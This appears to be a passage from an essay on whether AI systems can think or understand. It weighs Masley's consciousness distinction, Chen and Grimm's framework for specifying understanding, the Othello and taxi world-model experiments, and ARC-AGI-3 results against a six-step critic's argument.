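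Masley uses Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is felt character, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. He thinks AI could have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, and he neither assumes nor argues that it feels anything. He argues against a view he calls folk-Cartesianism, in which all the abilities of a mind come as one package, held together by a conscious observer inside. If these abilities can exist separately, a machine can have some of them without the others. He points out that nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts things, although only animals used to do that.

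He thinks the choice of words matters because people who deny that AI can think go on to infer what it can't do, especially that it will fail at new kinds of problems that require step-by-step reasoning. Researchers can test that prediction directly, as they did with detours for the taxi networks, and a system might pass whether or not anyone calls what it does thinking.

Masley's argument works less well against Smith, who objects that nothing matters to these systems, not that they lack an inner observer. Something might matter to a system because of how it feels to the system, or only because the system gives it priority. Masley sets the question of feeling aside at the start, so the essay doesn't tell us which, and it doesn't help someone who thinks feeling is what AI misses about experience.

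### Which system understands what?

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) think in *Machine understanding* that many of these disputes come from incomplete questions. They think anyone who asks whether AI understands should specify the system, what it is supposed to understand, and what would count as understanding it. The system might be a trained network, a network with access to tools or documents, or a network and a person working together. In the hospital, a camera system and the nurse together might understand the patient with pneumonia even if the camera system alone did not.

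They illustrate the third choice with two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION ignores air resistance, calculates $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ and gets 76% right. A scientist who thinks understanding consists of good performance on the test will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while one who thinks it consists of having the right internal structure will choose EQUATION. For a time that isn't in the table, such as 1.5 seconds, EQUATION gives about 11 metres and LOOK-UP gives no answer. So someone who cares only about performance can also prefer EQUATION, as long as performance includes new cases.

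The Othello and taxi experiments differ in this way, although both concern "world models". Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board inside their network. Vafa and colleagues defined having a map in terms of the routes a network allows, so an enormous table listing every valid route would pass their test. A critic who thinks that such a table understands nothing also needs to examine how the network works internally.

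Chen and colleagues consider two further requirements that some people would add. One concerns the system's history. Suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient, Alex, through many conversations, and that conversations with another patient, Alex B., would have left it in exactly the same internal state. We might say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met. If so, the difference lies in the therapist's past, just as the nurse's past makes her memory one of her patient and not of his exact copy.

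The other requirement concerns felt experience. Plausibly, nobody can truly understand another person's grief without having experienced grief. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may be needed to acquire such understanding without being what the understanding consists of. Perhaps only someone who has been in love can form an accurate model of love, but once they have formed it, they understand love because of the model.

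They don't say which account is correct, and think the choice should depend on what a system is for. Performance may be all that matters in a tool, while people may reasonably want more from a therapist or companion. This clears up some arguments in which people are talking about different things, but it doesn't settle the one with Smith. Even if he specifies the system, the target and the kind of understanding he means, his opponents will still deny that caring is part of it.

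### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a test of ability. It puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. At release, the highest score the foundation reported for a leading AI model was 0.50%. In September it reported 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day Astra scored 99.9% on another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the two Astra scores belong to different systems that share a set of weights, so the difference between them does not show progress over time.

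Even the lower score is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI models can handle only situations like those in their training. It suggests that Astra can learn a lot about how a new environment behaves while acting in it. But the score doesn't show how. Astra might build a coherent model of each environment, or it might rely on a collection of rules of thumb, as the taxi network apparently did on ordinary routes. The foundation itself doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence.

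No test like this can measure most of what critics of internal models care about. An environment that a system can solve has a goal, and whoever chose the goal also decided which details matter, but no one has decided that in advance for a hospital patient. The score would also be the same if an exact duplicate replaced the environment, and it doesn't depend on whether the system experiences anything as it plays.

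### What this means for the six steps

The Othello experiments support step 1, the claim that learned models keep regularities. They also show that those regularities can include hidden facts about a world, such as the colour of a square, as well as patterns in the data a network sees. The interventions show that a network's representations can affect what it does. But step 5 is about what thought consists of, and nobody has shown that predicting Othello moves is thinking.

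Step 6 assumes that the AI system has a good world model. The taxi experiment shows that accurate predictions aren't enough to establish this. But a system that fails because it lacks a coherent map doesn't support the critic's claim that something would be missing even if the map were perfect.

The domino computer supports step 6 for a reason unrelated to steps 2 to 5. Smith's argument is closer to those steps, because his claim that every way of registering the world leaves something out resembles step 3, but his verdict on AI depends mainly on whether anything matters to the AI. The case of Alex and Alex B. supports a version of step 6 about individual identity. It shows that a world model may not be enough to understand a particular person. It doesn't show that AI can't understand one, since the imagined therapist has the right history with Alex. ARC-AGI-3 counts against step 6 if understanding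 just means coping with new situations, but has little bearing on it if understanding means more than that.

None of this evidence tests steps 3 and 4 in AI, because none of the experiments involves a detail that has no pattern but matters anyway. A better test might be to give a system several weeks of video of one patient and then ask, on a morning when all his readings were in range, whether anything was wrong. If the system mentioned the folded newspaper, a defender of internal models could still say that it had learned his habits and noticed a departure from them. The test could rule that out only if the patient did something that broke no habit and fitted no known sign of illness, and a doctor later found that it had mattered.
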